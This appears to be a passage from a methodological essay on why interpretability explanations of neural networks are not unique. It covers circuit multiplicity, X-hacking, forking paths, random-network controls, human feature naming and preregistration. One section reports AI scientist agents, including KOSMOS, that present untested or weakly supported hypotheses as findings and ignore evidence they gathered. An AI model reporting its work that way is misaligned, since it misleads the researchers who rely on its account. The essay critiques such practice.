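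The researchers ran each of the network's circuits as if it were a complete network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logical steps, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activity. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like each algorithm's steps when someone intervened on them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, although they all pass the test used in the field.

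The researchers trained other networks and found the same result. When they increased the number of units per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the search that started from algorithms. Choosing only the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

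These are toy networks, and one finding suggests that realistic ones could be less ambiguous. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason to expect many valid circuits. It proves that some circuits with few connections in common produce nearly the same output, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network.

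Yavuz looked for multiple explanations of the same behavior in three language models, using riddles that take two steps. One riddle leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz set 12 units to the values they have when the model is asked only for the hero, and the models then preferred "Simba". Tests of all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units showed that four units were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all riddles and models, the full group of units changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer alone. Anyone who had found only one of those subsets could have presented it as the only mechanism.

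### Explanations that depend on the analyst's settings

Researchers can't list every circuit in a large network, so they choose settings for a search program, run it, and usually report the one circuit it returns. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the reported explanation depends on those settings. Mahale's motive was that European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and such a document is worth little if a second competent analyst would have written a different one.

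The study tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the standard task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale took every setting from published software and wrote down the plan and the decision rules before running the main analysis. The settings covered seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to switch off the rest of the network and how to measure success. The plan included 18,480 combinations of these settings, but one search method did not run, which left 15,840. In more than half of these, no circuit met the threshold for success. The remaining 7,561 each produced an explanation.

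A fixed program translated each circuit into a short claim about whether the early, middle or late layers did most of the work and how large the circuit was. Mahale then calculated the chance that two combinations of settings, picked at random, lead to different claims:

disagreement = 1 − (sum over claims of n × (n − 1)) / (N × (N − 1))

Here n is the number of combinations that gave a particular claim, and N is the total number of combinations, 7,561. The disagreement was 73.2%. The most common claim, early layers and a large circuit, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, late layers and a small circuit, came from 28.5%. Standardising the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%.

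The 73.2% overstates how much the analyses contradict each other. Most small circuits pointed to late layers and most large ones to early layers, but both could be true, because the indispensable core of a mechanism may lie late in the network while most of its supporting parts lie early. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. So the search does find something about the network, but a single run can't show even roughly where a behaviour is located. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the surviving explanations came from one of the four measures of success.

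### One visible feature with several causes

Multiplicity affects visible features as well as circuits. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) looked for the visible features behind eight medical predictions. For each task, they trained a network and then a generative model that could alter one property of an image at a time. They automatically selected the properties that most often changed the network's score. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looked at the altered images, named each property and discussed why it might predict the outcome.

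| Prediction | AUC | A feature that raised the score | What might connect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, from the outer eye | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign of cataract |
| High blood sugar, from the outer eye | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margins | Gland disease common in diabetes; medication, irritants or make-up |
| Low haemoglobin, from the outer eye | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner | Sex and age, which are linked to both |
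| Male sex, from the retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the layer beneath the retina | Short-sightedness or eye pigment, if they differ between the men and women in the data |
| Smoking, from the retina | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known effect of smoking, but hard to separate from heart disease |
| High blood pressure, from the retina | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign of heart disease |
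| Black patient, from a chest X-ray | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Bone density, which may reflect environment, nutrition or other unmeasured factors |

According to a summary by Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), the panel used four categories: known associations, known associations that needed more statistical work, new associations, and associations with a strong likelihood of confounding or other bias. Confounding means that a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome. Eyeliner is the clearest case. It has no effect on the blood, but it can help the network predict haemoglobin because women wear more eyeliner than men and women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin.

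The altered images are evidence for the claim about the model, but not for one cause over another. Paler eyelid margins would raise the blood-sugar score whether the paleness came from diabetes or from a habit more common among people with diabetes. Lang and colleagues say that their method produces hypotheses and does not establish causes.

Some of the panel's discussions show how easily people can explain a result in either direction. A thicker arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that is common in old age, lowered the score for high blood sugar. This was surprising because blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suggested that the screening programme that supplied the photographs had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving older patients who were unusually healthy. That may be right, but if a thicker arcus had raised the score, age alone would have explained it. To test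 the panel's suggestion, someone would have to check whether blood sugar falls with age among the patients who stayed.

Exposure in chest X-rays is an even more awkward case. According to the paper's abstract, underexposed images got higher abnormality scores, but according to its results section, overexposed ones did. The proposed cause is that sicker patients are often X-rayed in bed with portable machines, whose images vary more in exposure. This fits both versions, since more variation would produce more images of both kinds.

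The researchers also tested a possible explanation for another X-ray feature. A higher collarbone lowered the score for "Black patient". Collarbones look higher in X-rays taken in bed, and since Black patients are more often in hospital, the panel had expected the opposite effect. One possible explanation was that this dataset had relatively more white patients among the bedside images. Lang and Cole-Lewis report that they compared bedside X-rays with the others and found a racial difference in the direction this explanation predicts. Because the comparison could have contradicted it, this is the best-supported of the panel's surprising explanations, though the result does not show that the type of X-ray is why the network responds to the collarbone.

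Studies of the retinal predictions have identified different features. Poplin's heat maps pointed mainly to the optic disc, and Delavari's altered photographs to both the disc and the vessels. Lang and colleagues, who followed Poplin's approach on British photographs, found that the relevant vessels were in the layer beneath the retina, but the association ran in the opposite direction from what earlier research on that layer had suggested. Because the networks differ, each finding could be right about its own network. The findings could also each describe part of one set of features that vary together.

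### Whether the rivals are really different

One objection to counting rival explanations is that many of them may be the same explanation in different words. For example, no photograph could distinguish "the male score rises with the width of the vessels relative to the disc" from "the male score falls with the width of the disc relative to the vessels". Méloux and colleagues mention an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

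The best evidence for this reply comes from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied how five language models copy a sequence: after "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". They ran the same circuit search on bands of words from common to rare and found 75 circuits that looked different. Connections found only with one band also helped with the others, so the different circuits were not good evidence that the models process rare words in a special way. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks on a task with two rules that relied on different parts of the network, and the tests told the two apart.

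Mahale's circuits failed a similar check. If two circuits are versions of one mechanism, they should get the same examples right and the same ones wrong. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what their error rates alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015 and stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the input, while Mahale also changed the search method and the measure of success.

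The reply applies only to explanations whose rivals predict the same result for every input and every intervention. Anyone who relies on it has to show that this is true of the rivals in question. It would not apply to the ring and vessel explanations, because they predict different results for a photograph with a dark ring and narrow vessels.

### Whether an explanation only has to be useful

Another reply, a pragmatic one that Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation need not be the only correct one if it helps people predict or control the system. For someone who only wants to predict a network's scores on more photographs from the same clinics, "uses the ring" is as good as "uses the vessels", even if the ring explanation is false.

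That defence holds only for the stated use. A new camera that makes all rings look lighter would mislead a network that uses the ring but not one that uses the vessels, so a hospital buying the camera needs to know which kind of network it has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic view but still calls for statistical safeguards, partly because the usual methods can find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. It argues that people are free to choose an explanation's purpose, but that once they have chosen, which explanation serves it best is a matter of fact. It also argues that if several serve it equally well, people should report all of them.

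### Summarising over all good models

Statisticians have a more constructive response: stop asking how important a feature is to one model and ask how important it is across all the good ones. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, begin with a reference model and a tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen type whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. For each of these models they calculate its reliance on a feature:

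reliance = error with the feature scrambled / error with the feature intact

Scrambling a feature gives each person someone else's value, so the feature no longer carries information about the outcome. A model's reliance on the feature is 1 if its error stays the same after scrambling and 2 if its error doubles. The result is the range of reliance across the set of good models. If even the lowest reliance is well above 1, every good model of that type needs the feature. If the highest is close to 1, none of them depends on it much.

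For the ring and the vessels, the range for each feature would start at 1, because a model can ignore either one and use the other. It would extend far above 1, because a model can also depend entirely on either one. Such a wide range is appropriate, since the data don't show which feature matters. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the rearrest tool, whose workings are secret. They looked at models that reproduce its scores fairly well and concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

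*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists later versions that report a full distribution of importance instead of a range. Such summaries still support claims about the data, because they show whether good prediction requires a feature. They don't show which features a particular network uses unless the range is very narrow. They are also hard to apply to superhuman predictors, most of which are neural networks. Fisher and colleagues described computing the range for networks as an open problem.

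A common shortcut is to train several models and average their explanations, but Bensmail's results give reason for caution. He simulated researchers who try a series of penalty settings, average the importance of each gene and publish the top 50. The published list shared 41 genes with the most similar single model, but where the researcher had centred the series almost entirely determined which model that was. HMGCS2, which was prominent under strong penalties, appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the list mixed the genes of the two extremes more fully than any model they had fitted. Bensmail also rebuilt a published search for disease markers and repeated it on 20 resamples of its patients. The closest single model contained 23 of the 50 genes that averaging would report, and no gene appeared in all 20.

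## How picking the most convincing explanation misleads

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually report the one that convinces them most. Readers then see that explanation and its supporting results but not the alternatives, so it looks better supported than it is. This can happen even when everyone is honest.

### Forking paths

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the general problem in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). Anyone who analyses data makes many reasonable choices, such as which cases to exclude and what to measure. If the data influence those choices, different data would have led to a different analysis, and each possible analysis was another chance to find something. A p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, is correct only if the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked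 like.

In p-hacking, researchers run many analyses and report the ones that worked. A researcher on a forking path may run only one, chosen after looking at the data. Suppose an ophthalmologist predicts that men's retinal vessels differ from women's. She looks through some photographs, notices that the men's veins seem wider, measures the veins in those photographs and finds a difference with a p-value of 0.03. If the arteries had seemed wider, she would have measured the arteries. She stated her hypothesis first, ran one test and reported it truthfully, but her chance of a false alarm was higher than the p-value suggests.

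Explaining a predictor involves at least five such choices.

| Choice | Options for a network that predicts sex from the retina |
|---|---|
| Model | Which of several equally accurate networks to explain |
| Method | Heat maps, edited photographs, a stand-in model or the network's internal units |
| Examples shown | Random photographs, those with the highest scores or those with the clearest change |
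| Wording | "Wider vessels", "more prominent vessels" or "more contrast around the vessels" |
| Who names the feature | The network's makers, eye doctors or people who know nothing about eyes |

With three options for each of five choices, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to arrive at an explanation. Many will lead to the same explanation, but Mahale's comparison of thousands of defensible analyses of one language model shows how often they lead to different ones. The wording is the easiest choice to change late. "More prominent vessels" can mean wider, darker or sharper vessels, so whoever proposed the explanation can wait to see which meaning holds up in new photographs.

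### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose someone tests 20 worthless explanations, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If the explanations overlap, so that they tend to pass or fail together, the chance is between 5% and 64%. A researcher who knows there were 20 tests can require a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 from each, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. On a forking path, nobody knows what number to divide by, because most of the tests never took place.

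Picking the best also exaggerates the size of an effect. Suppose 20 features have no relation to a network's score, and someone measures their correlations with it in about 400 photographs. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured correlation and the true one, is then 0.05. The largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle:

average best correlation ≈ 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09

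If strong negative correlations count too, the winning feature's correlation averages about 0.11 in size. In new photographs, it will be zero on average. A feature with a real but weak correlation that came first out of 20 probably also benefited from chance, so its correlation will usually shrink when someone measures it again.

A striking pattern in the examples helps make an explanation convincing, and luck can produce such patterns. People who choose an explanation because it is convincing may therefore be selecting a lucky pattern, even if they never compare correlations.

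### Searching for a wanted explanation

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when someone exploits these choices on purpose. X-hacking means searching through accurate models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. For example, a company might look for a model whose explanation suggests that the company's decisions did not depend on a protected characteristic. Every step of the analysis could survive peer review, because the deception lies in not reporting the other models.

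The researchers took 23 public datasets, all tables for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For each dataset, they trained a standard model and used Shapley values to find its most important feature. They ran a program that builds and tunes models automatically, and looked for models that were more accurate than the standard one but did not have that feature among their top three. After an hour per dataset, they found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For roughly another third, almost every more accurate model had different top features.

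The choice of model could also reverse the direction of an effect. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models associated greater height with lower risk, while others, including the standard model, associated it with higher risk or showed no effect. An analyst could have published whichever result they wanted.

That program had searched only for accuracy. When the researchers made it search for models that were accurate and also gave the chosen feature low importance, it found one within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of these searches took less than six minutes, and one took three seconds. The researchers also ran 12-hour searches on the four most important features of every dataset, 92 in all, and found no usable model for 20 of them.

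A feature's importance is easier to shift to other features when they carry much of the same information. In simulations with two overlapping features, the researchers could shift importance from one to the other without losing accuracy, but they could shift less of it when the features shared less information. This doesn't work if every feature is independent of the rest. The dark ring and the wide vessels posed the same problem, but here someone is choosing which feature looks important. Photographs contain a lot of overlapping information, so explanations of image models are probably vulnerable too, although the experiments covered only tables.

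The Shapley values that an X-hacker reports can be correct for the chosen model, but it is misleading to suggest that they describe the data. If a hospital already uses a particular network, nobody can swap it for a more convenient one, but the other four choices in the table are still available.

Sharma and colleagues propose that a reviewer with access to the data could build many reasonable models, plot how important the feature is in each, and see where the published value falls. A value at the far edge of the plot would suggest that the model was chosen for its explanation, though the reviewer also has to choose which models are reasonable. The researchers present no evidence that anyone has X-hacked a published result. But an honest researcher can do the same search more slowly by trying a few models and stopping at the first explanation that makes sense.

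### Explanations written by AI

A detailed mechanism with references used to take an expert time to write, so it showed at least that an expert had thought about the matter. Language models can now write one for almost any result. KOSMOS is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses on its own. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They calculated the strength of each effect, then repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes, or random gene sets of the same size.

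The table has four rows because one hypothesis includes a claim about each of two genes. In the table, "active" means that a gene had high expression before radiation.

| Claim | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes have a stronger response from p53, a protein that reacts to such damage | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Failed |
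| The activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Failed |
| The activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
| A score from 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients; hazard ratio of 2.46 | 1.7% for concordance; 37% for the hazard ratio | Ambiguous |

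Concordance is a version of the AUC for outcomes that take time to occur, and the hazard ratio measures how steeply risk rises with the score. The 12-gene score ranked patients better than most random scores did, but risk rose just as steeply with many of the random scores. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the 12-gene score mostly reflects how fast the tumour's cells divide, which many other sets of genes would also reflect.

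The p53 claim is an example of a convincing but unsupported explanation. Biologists know that damaged DNA activates p53, and KOSMOS presented the link as an interesting discovery. But four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so even a perfect result would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. The audit counts the claim as refuted, but it would be more accurate to say that four cell lines were too few to support it.

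The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks, because the audit used the same data as KOSMOS and compared CDO1 with random genes as if someone had named it in advance. If KOSMOS found CDO1 by scanning thousands of genes for a strong correlation, the gene it picked would rank near the top even if no gene mattered. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that independent data would make a better test, and until someone runs that test, CDO1 is only a promising candidate.

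A polished explanation also hides how the system reached its conclusion. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps that AI agents took in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific tasks, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in only 26% it revised its hypothesis after a result contradicted it. A language model labelled the records, and newer models have since replaced the three tested, so the rates may be different now. It therefore helps to ask for the record of the analysis, including any dropped hypotheses, as well as the final explanation.

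### Whether plausibility counts as evidence

There is a good argument for preferring plausible explanations. What experts already know is evidence too, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with a test:

odds after passing = odds before × (chance of passing if true / chance of passing if false)

If a test passes 80% of true explanations and 5% of false ones, passing multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by 16. An explanation that had an even chance of being true before the test then has a 94% chance, while one that started at 1 in 50 has about a 25% chance. Treating the two results alike would ignore how plausible each explanation was before the test, and a researcher who can run only one experiment should usually test the more plausible explanation.

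This argument works only with odds that someone could have given before seeing the result. A mechanism thought up afterwards doesn't provide them, and neither does the approval of an ophthalmologist who would have accepted the opposite claim about men's vessels. A simple check is to describe the opposite result to another expert and ask for an explanation. If that explanation is equally good, the plausibility of the original one doesn't support it.

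Even a genuine prior biases the choice of explanation when the predictor is superhuman. Experts find an explanation plausible if it agrees with what they believe, but a predictor can outperform them by using something they don't know about. Choosing by plausibility therefore favours explanations of what the predictor has in common with experts over explanations of why it outperforms them.

The KOSMOS audit offers weak evidence of this. The claim closest to textbook biology failed, while the best result was for CDO1, a gene not usually associated with radiation response. But four claims are far too few to establish a pattern, and Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the literature on metabolism and stress may have led KOSMOS to CDO1, in which case plausibility helped.

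Researchers can sensibly use plausibility to decide which explanations to test first and how strong the evidence for each should be. They should not use it to choose between two explanations that have passed the same tests, unless someone wrote down a reason for preferring one before the results came in.

### Running the procedure where there is nothing to find

One safeguard is to run the whole procedure on a case where no real explanation exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some whose signal was related to the emotions in the photographs.

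Methods for explaining networks can also produce convincing results when the network has learned nothing. Heat maps can look just as sensible after someone replaces the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful components in untrained language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a small demonstration using 300 sentences from film reviews and a language model with random weights. Parts of the model's internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could use that activity to predict this better than chance.

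Correcting for the number of tests removes correlations that arise by chance, but it doesn't help when an effect is much stronger than chance and no stronger than in an untrained network. An untrained network still passes on information about the words in a sentence, so a classifier can often work out the sentiment from the network's activity. That result shows nothing about what a network learned in training, so the right comparison for a trained network is an untrained one.

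To use this control on a network that predicts sex from the retina, researchers would take a network of the same design with random weights and change nothing else. They would make edited photographs with the same generative model, show them to the same kind of people with the same instructions, and record how many named the same feature. They would then repeat this with new random weights and calculate:

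p = (1 + control runs that did at least as well as the real one) / (1 + all control runs)

If 20 control runs all do worse, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The human part matters because a generative model turns any instruction into a realistic change. A random network may happen to give slightly darker photographs higher scores, and everyone would then agree that the edited photographs were darker. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that people have found something the network learned about sex.

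In a second control, the researchers shuffle the labels so that each training photograph gets the label of another, randomly chosen patient. They then train a new network and repeat every later step. This network learns something, but nothing true about men and women. If people can still name a feature and find a convincing reason for it, then having a convincing reason is not evidence for the original explanation.

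For methods that only read a network's internal activity, these controls take little compute, and many need no retraining. Panels of people cost more, but researchers could save money by mixing control pairs in with the real ones, without telling the panel which is which.

Passing these controls shows that the procedure responds to something real, but not which explanation is right, because two competing explanations, such as the dark ring and the wide vessels, can both pass.

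### Letting other people name the feature

The other safeguard is to let people who aren't looking for an explanation do the naming. Ludwig and Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, describe the "Rorschach test problem": if two researchers look at edited images and come up with an idea, nobody can tell whether it came from the images or from the researchers' imagination. Their solution was to show the images to strangers and check whether the strangers independently named the same thing.

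The two economists studied how judges in one North Carolina county decided whom to keep in jail before trial. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. Its AUC was 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and sex, so the mug shot alone gave 45% of the fuller model's gain over guessing. Ordinary people who saw two mug shots and guessed which defendant had been jailed were right 51.4% of the time. Age, sex, race, skin colour, traits such as attractiveness, and people's guesses together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's scores.

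Two real mug shots differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the score, so comparing them would have told people little. The researchers instead trained a generative model on mug shots and used it to change an artificial face step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. In one example the chance rose from 13% to 41% while the face remained realistic.

They first tried the method on a network that predicts age, where they knew the answer. People picked the older of two edited faces 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. This positive control shows that the procedure can find a feature that is there. A network trained on shuffled decisions would be the negative control.

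For the jail predictions, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of edited faces and guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail. They earned five cents for each correct guess and learned the right answer after every pair. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. They then described the difference in their own words. Three assistants who did not know the findings sorted the descriptions into groups. Nearly 40% of the participants had named how well-groomed the person looked.

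The participants could still have been wrong about what they had learned. So 343 other people rated more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. In the 9,604 mug shots held back from training, better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of jail, with a correlation of about −0.16. With that many photographs, the best of 20 unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.02, so luck in choosing the feature can't explain the result. But "well-groomed" is evidently less precise than it sounds. Two people's ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14, and the researchers had to average about 11 ratings for each held-back photograph.

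In a second round, the researchers looked for features other than grooming. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating and a similar skin colour, then trained a new network on these pairs so that it could not use grooming to tell the two groups apart. A new group of 52 people looked at faces edited with this network, and about 22% of their comments described how heavy or full the face was. Separate raters again scored the real mug shots, this time for fullness, and fuller faces had lower predicted chances of jail.

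Both features also predicted what the judges did. The quarter of defendants with the highest grooming ratings went to jail 5.5 percentage points less often than the quarter with the lowest, and for full faces the gap was 7 points. By comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. The researchers had also set aside 19,009 cases until a journal accepted the paper, and the main results were similar in those cases.

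A neglected appearance could be a sign of something else that judges respond to, so these gaps do not show that appearance itself influences judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the mug shots for signs of mental illness and poverty, and the two features still predicted jail after they controlled for those ratings. They then ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played the judge and chose which of two artificial defendants to detain. The researchers randomly assigned each defendant a criminal record and a face edited to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less full. Participants were more likely to detain the less groomed and the thinner-faced defendants. Because the assignment was random, nothing else about the defendants can explain the difference. But the participants weren't judges and no one was actually jailed, so the researchers say that only an experiment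 in real courts could settle the question.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the claim about the data, at least in this county. One suggestive experiment, with people who were not judges, supports the claim about the world. The claim about the model rests on correlations and on edited faces in which everything that affected the score could change at once. Nobody reports changing only the grooming and checking whether the network's score changes. The explanation is also far from complete, since grooming and fullness of face together account for about 6% of the variation in the network's scores, or 27% with all the previously known features included.

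The study also shows how choosing explanations by plausibility could have misled the researchers. They asked 15 people who work for a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base these decisions on. The participants mentioned criminal records, judges who misunderstand the law and the social circumstances behind a record. Race was the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned at first. Even after seeing mug shots, few mentioned grooming and only one mentioned anything like a full face. If the researchers had used these opinions to decide which explanations to pursue, they would probably have ranked grooming and a full face near the bottom.

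But when these practitioners guessed from mug shots who had been jailed, they did about as well as the network. By that measure, the network is superhuman only compared with ordinary people, though the comparison is rough because it rests on just 360 guesses. Together, the practitioners' guesses and the network's scores predicted the decisions about twice as well as either alone, which suggests that the practitioners and the network relied on different information.

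Specialists can also name the patterns a network finds. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024) used a network to sort retinal scans into 30 groups of similar images without using any diagnoses. Two teams of eye doctors, working separately, looked at 10 images from each group and listed up to three features that most of them shared. They then looked at 10 more images from the group and kept only the descriptions that also fitted most of those. The teams gave matching descriptions for 27 of the 30 groups, but for four of those groups the descriptions were about the quality of the scan, not the eye.

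This kind of agreement makes it unlikely that one person imagined the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a mistaken belief that everyone shares. Eye doctors learn the same signs from textbooks, so two teams can agree on a familiar sign and both miss the less familiar one that the network responds to. People without medical training share fewer of those expectations but may lack the words for what they see. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that their procedure can't produce a concept that people don't yet understand, so if a predictor depends on one, the panel's members will either disagree or settle on the closest concept they can name.

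## Fixing the claim and setting data aside before the test

Prespecification keeps the researcher from choosing an analysis to fit the test data. Before seeing those data, the researcher writes down the claim, the test and the result that would refute the claim, usually in a time-stamped form on a public registry. This works only while the data are unseen, so the researcher also has to set some data aside.

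### Writing the claim down

The darker ring around the optic disc is a good example because Delavari and colleagues published an exact rule for scoring it. A program shifts each photograph's average brightness to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, draws a ring from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times its radius, and averages the brightness inside the ring. In their final set of photographs, the average was 0.669 for men and 0.682 for women. The gap is 0.24 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance between one photograph and the average. If brightness follows a bell curve, choosing the darker ring in a random pair of one man and one woman would identify the man about 57% of the time, so the ring alone falls far short of an AUC of 0.97.

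A plan for testing the ring on new photographs could look like this. The numbers are choices, and another researcher could defend different ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Men have a darker ring around the optic disc than women |
| Feature and scoring rule | Average brightness from the disc's edge to 1.4 disc radii, adjusted as above; whoever outlines the disc knows neither the patient's sex nor the network's score |
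| Direction | Darker in men |
| Smallest size that matters | 0.1 standard deviations |
| Population | Adults aged 40 to 70 without diabetes or eye disease, from two clinics that supplied no earlier photographs |
| Exclusions | Photographs that a grader who does not know the patient's sex rejects as unreadable; the second eye of any patient |
| Comparison | 800 men and 800 women, matched for age, ethnicity and make of camera |
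| Rivals considered | Eye length: the gap disappears between men and women with equally long eyes. Uneven lighting: a patch far from the disc is darker in men by as much |
| Refuting result | The 95% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely below 0.1. If it lies entirely above 0.1, the claim passes; otherwise the test is undecided |

With 800 people of each sex, the claim has about an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is 0.24. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) also matched men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and other factors in a follow-up study of diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Eye length is a rival explanation because men's eyes are longer on average. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* examines how a sex score built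 from retinal measurements relates to eye length and body height.

The plan should also record how the researcher arrived at the claim. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. For a retinal network, researchers would similarly list the networks, explanation methods and features they tried and dropped.

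### Dividing the data

Researchers who build predictors usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for measuring the final version once. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose that researchers also fill in a form in two stages. Before training, they record the question, the outcome, the data and the measure of success. After choosing the final model and before opening the test set, they record how they built the model and any changes of plan.

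A study of social media shows why the early entries matter. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least 10 times can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts are shared that often. A model that predicts the number of shares from the same data explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the more impressive result and drop the other.

In the form's worked example, the importance of features appears only as an exploratory analysis. Someone who wants to claim an explanation needs a further entry, made after the explanation is worded and before anyone tests it, and data to go with it. That gives three parts:

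- a training part, which includes the usual validation and test sets;
- a discovery part, where people look at heat maps or edited examples, name features and try out scoring rules;
- a lockbox, which stays closed until the model and the claim are both frozen.

Ludwig and Mullainathan's 19,009 reserved jail cases were a lockbox of this kind.

The model's own test set can't serve as the lockbox. A good test result shows that the model's scores are accurate, but not what produces them. The accuracy of Korot's model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside photographs, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, but neither figure shows whether the model used the ring or the vessels. People also often look at test photographs while searching for an explanation. Delavari and colleagues made some of their altered images from the test set, so those photographs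 had already influenced the hypotheses, even though the network had never trained on them.

For that reason they set aside 500 other photographs. They tested their 14 hypotheses on 100 of these, then tested nine of them on the remaining 400 and confirmed five. The table gives some of the gaps between men and women, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Gap in 100 photographs | Gap in 400 photographs | Confirmed |
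|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage of the whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Darkness of the ring | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

All nine gaps shrank. Some shrinkage is normal after picking the strongest of several results, but the gap in vessel branches fell by more than three standard errors, so the two sets of photographs may also have differed.

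A split should separate patients, not just photographs, because two photographs of one person are not independent evidence. An earlier version of the study, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, lists 75 patients in the smaller set and 297 in the larger one, but only 367 in total, so five people seem to have supplied photographs to both, which is a small leak.

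### What splitting costs

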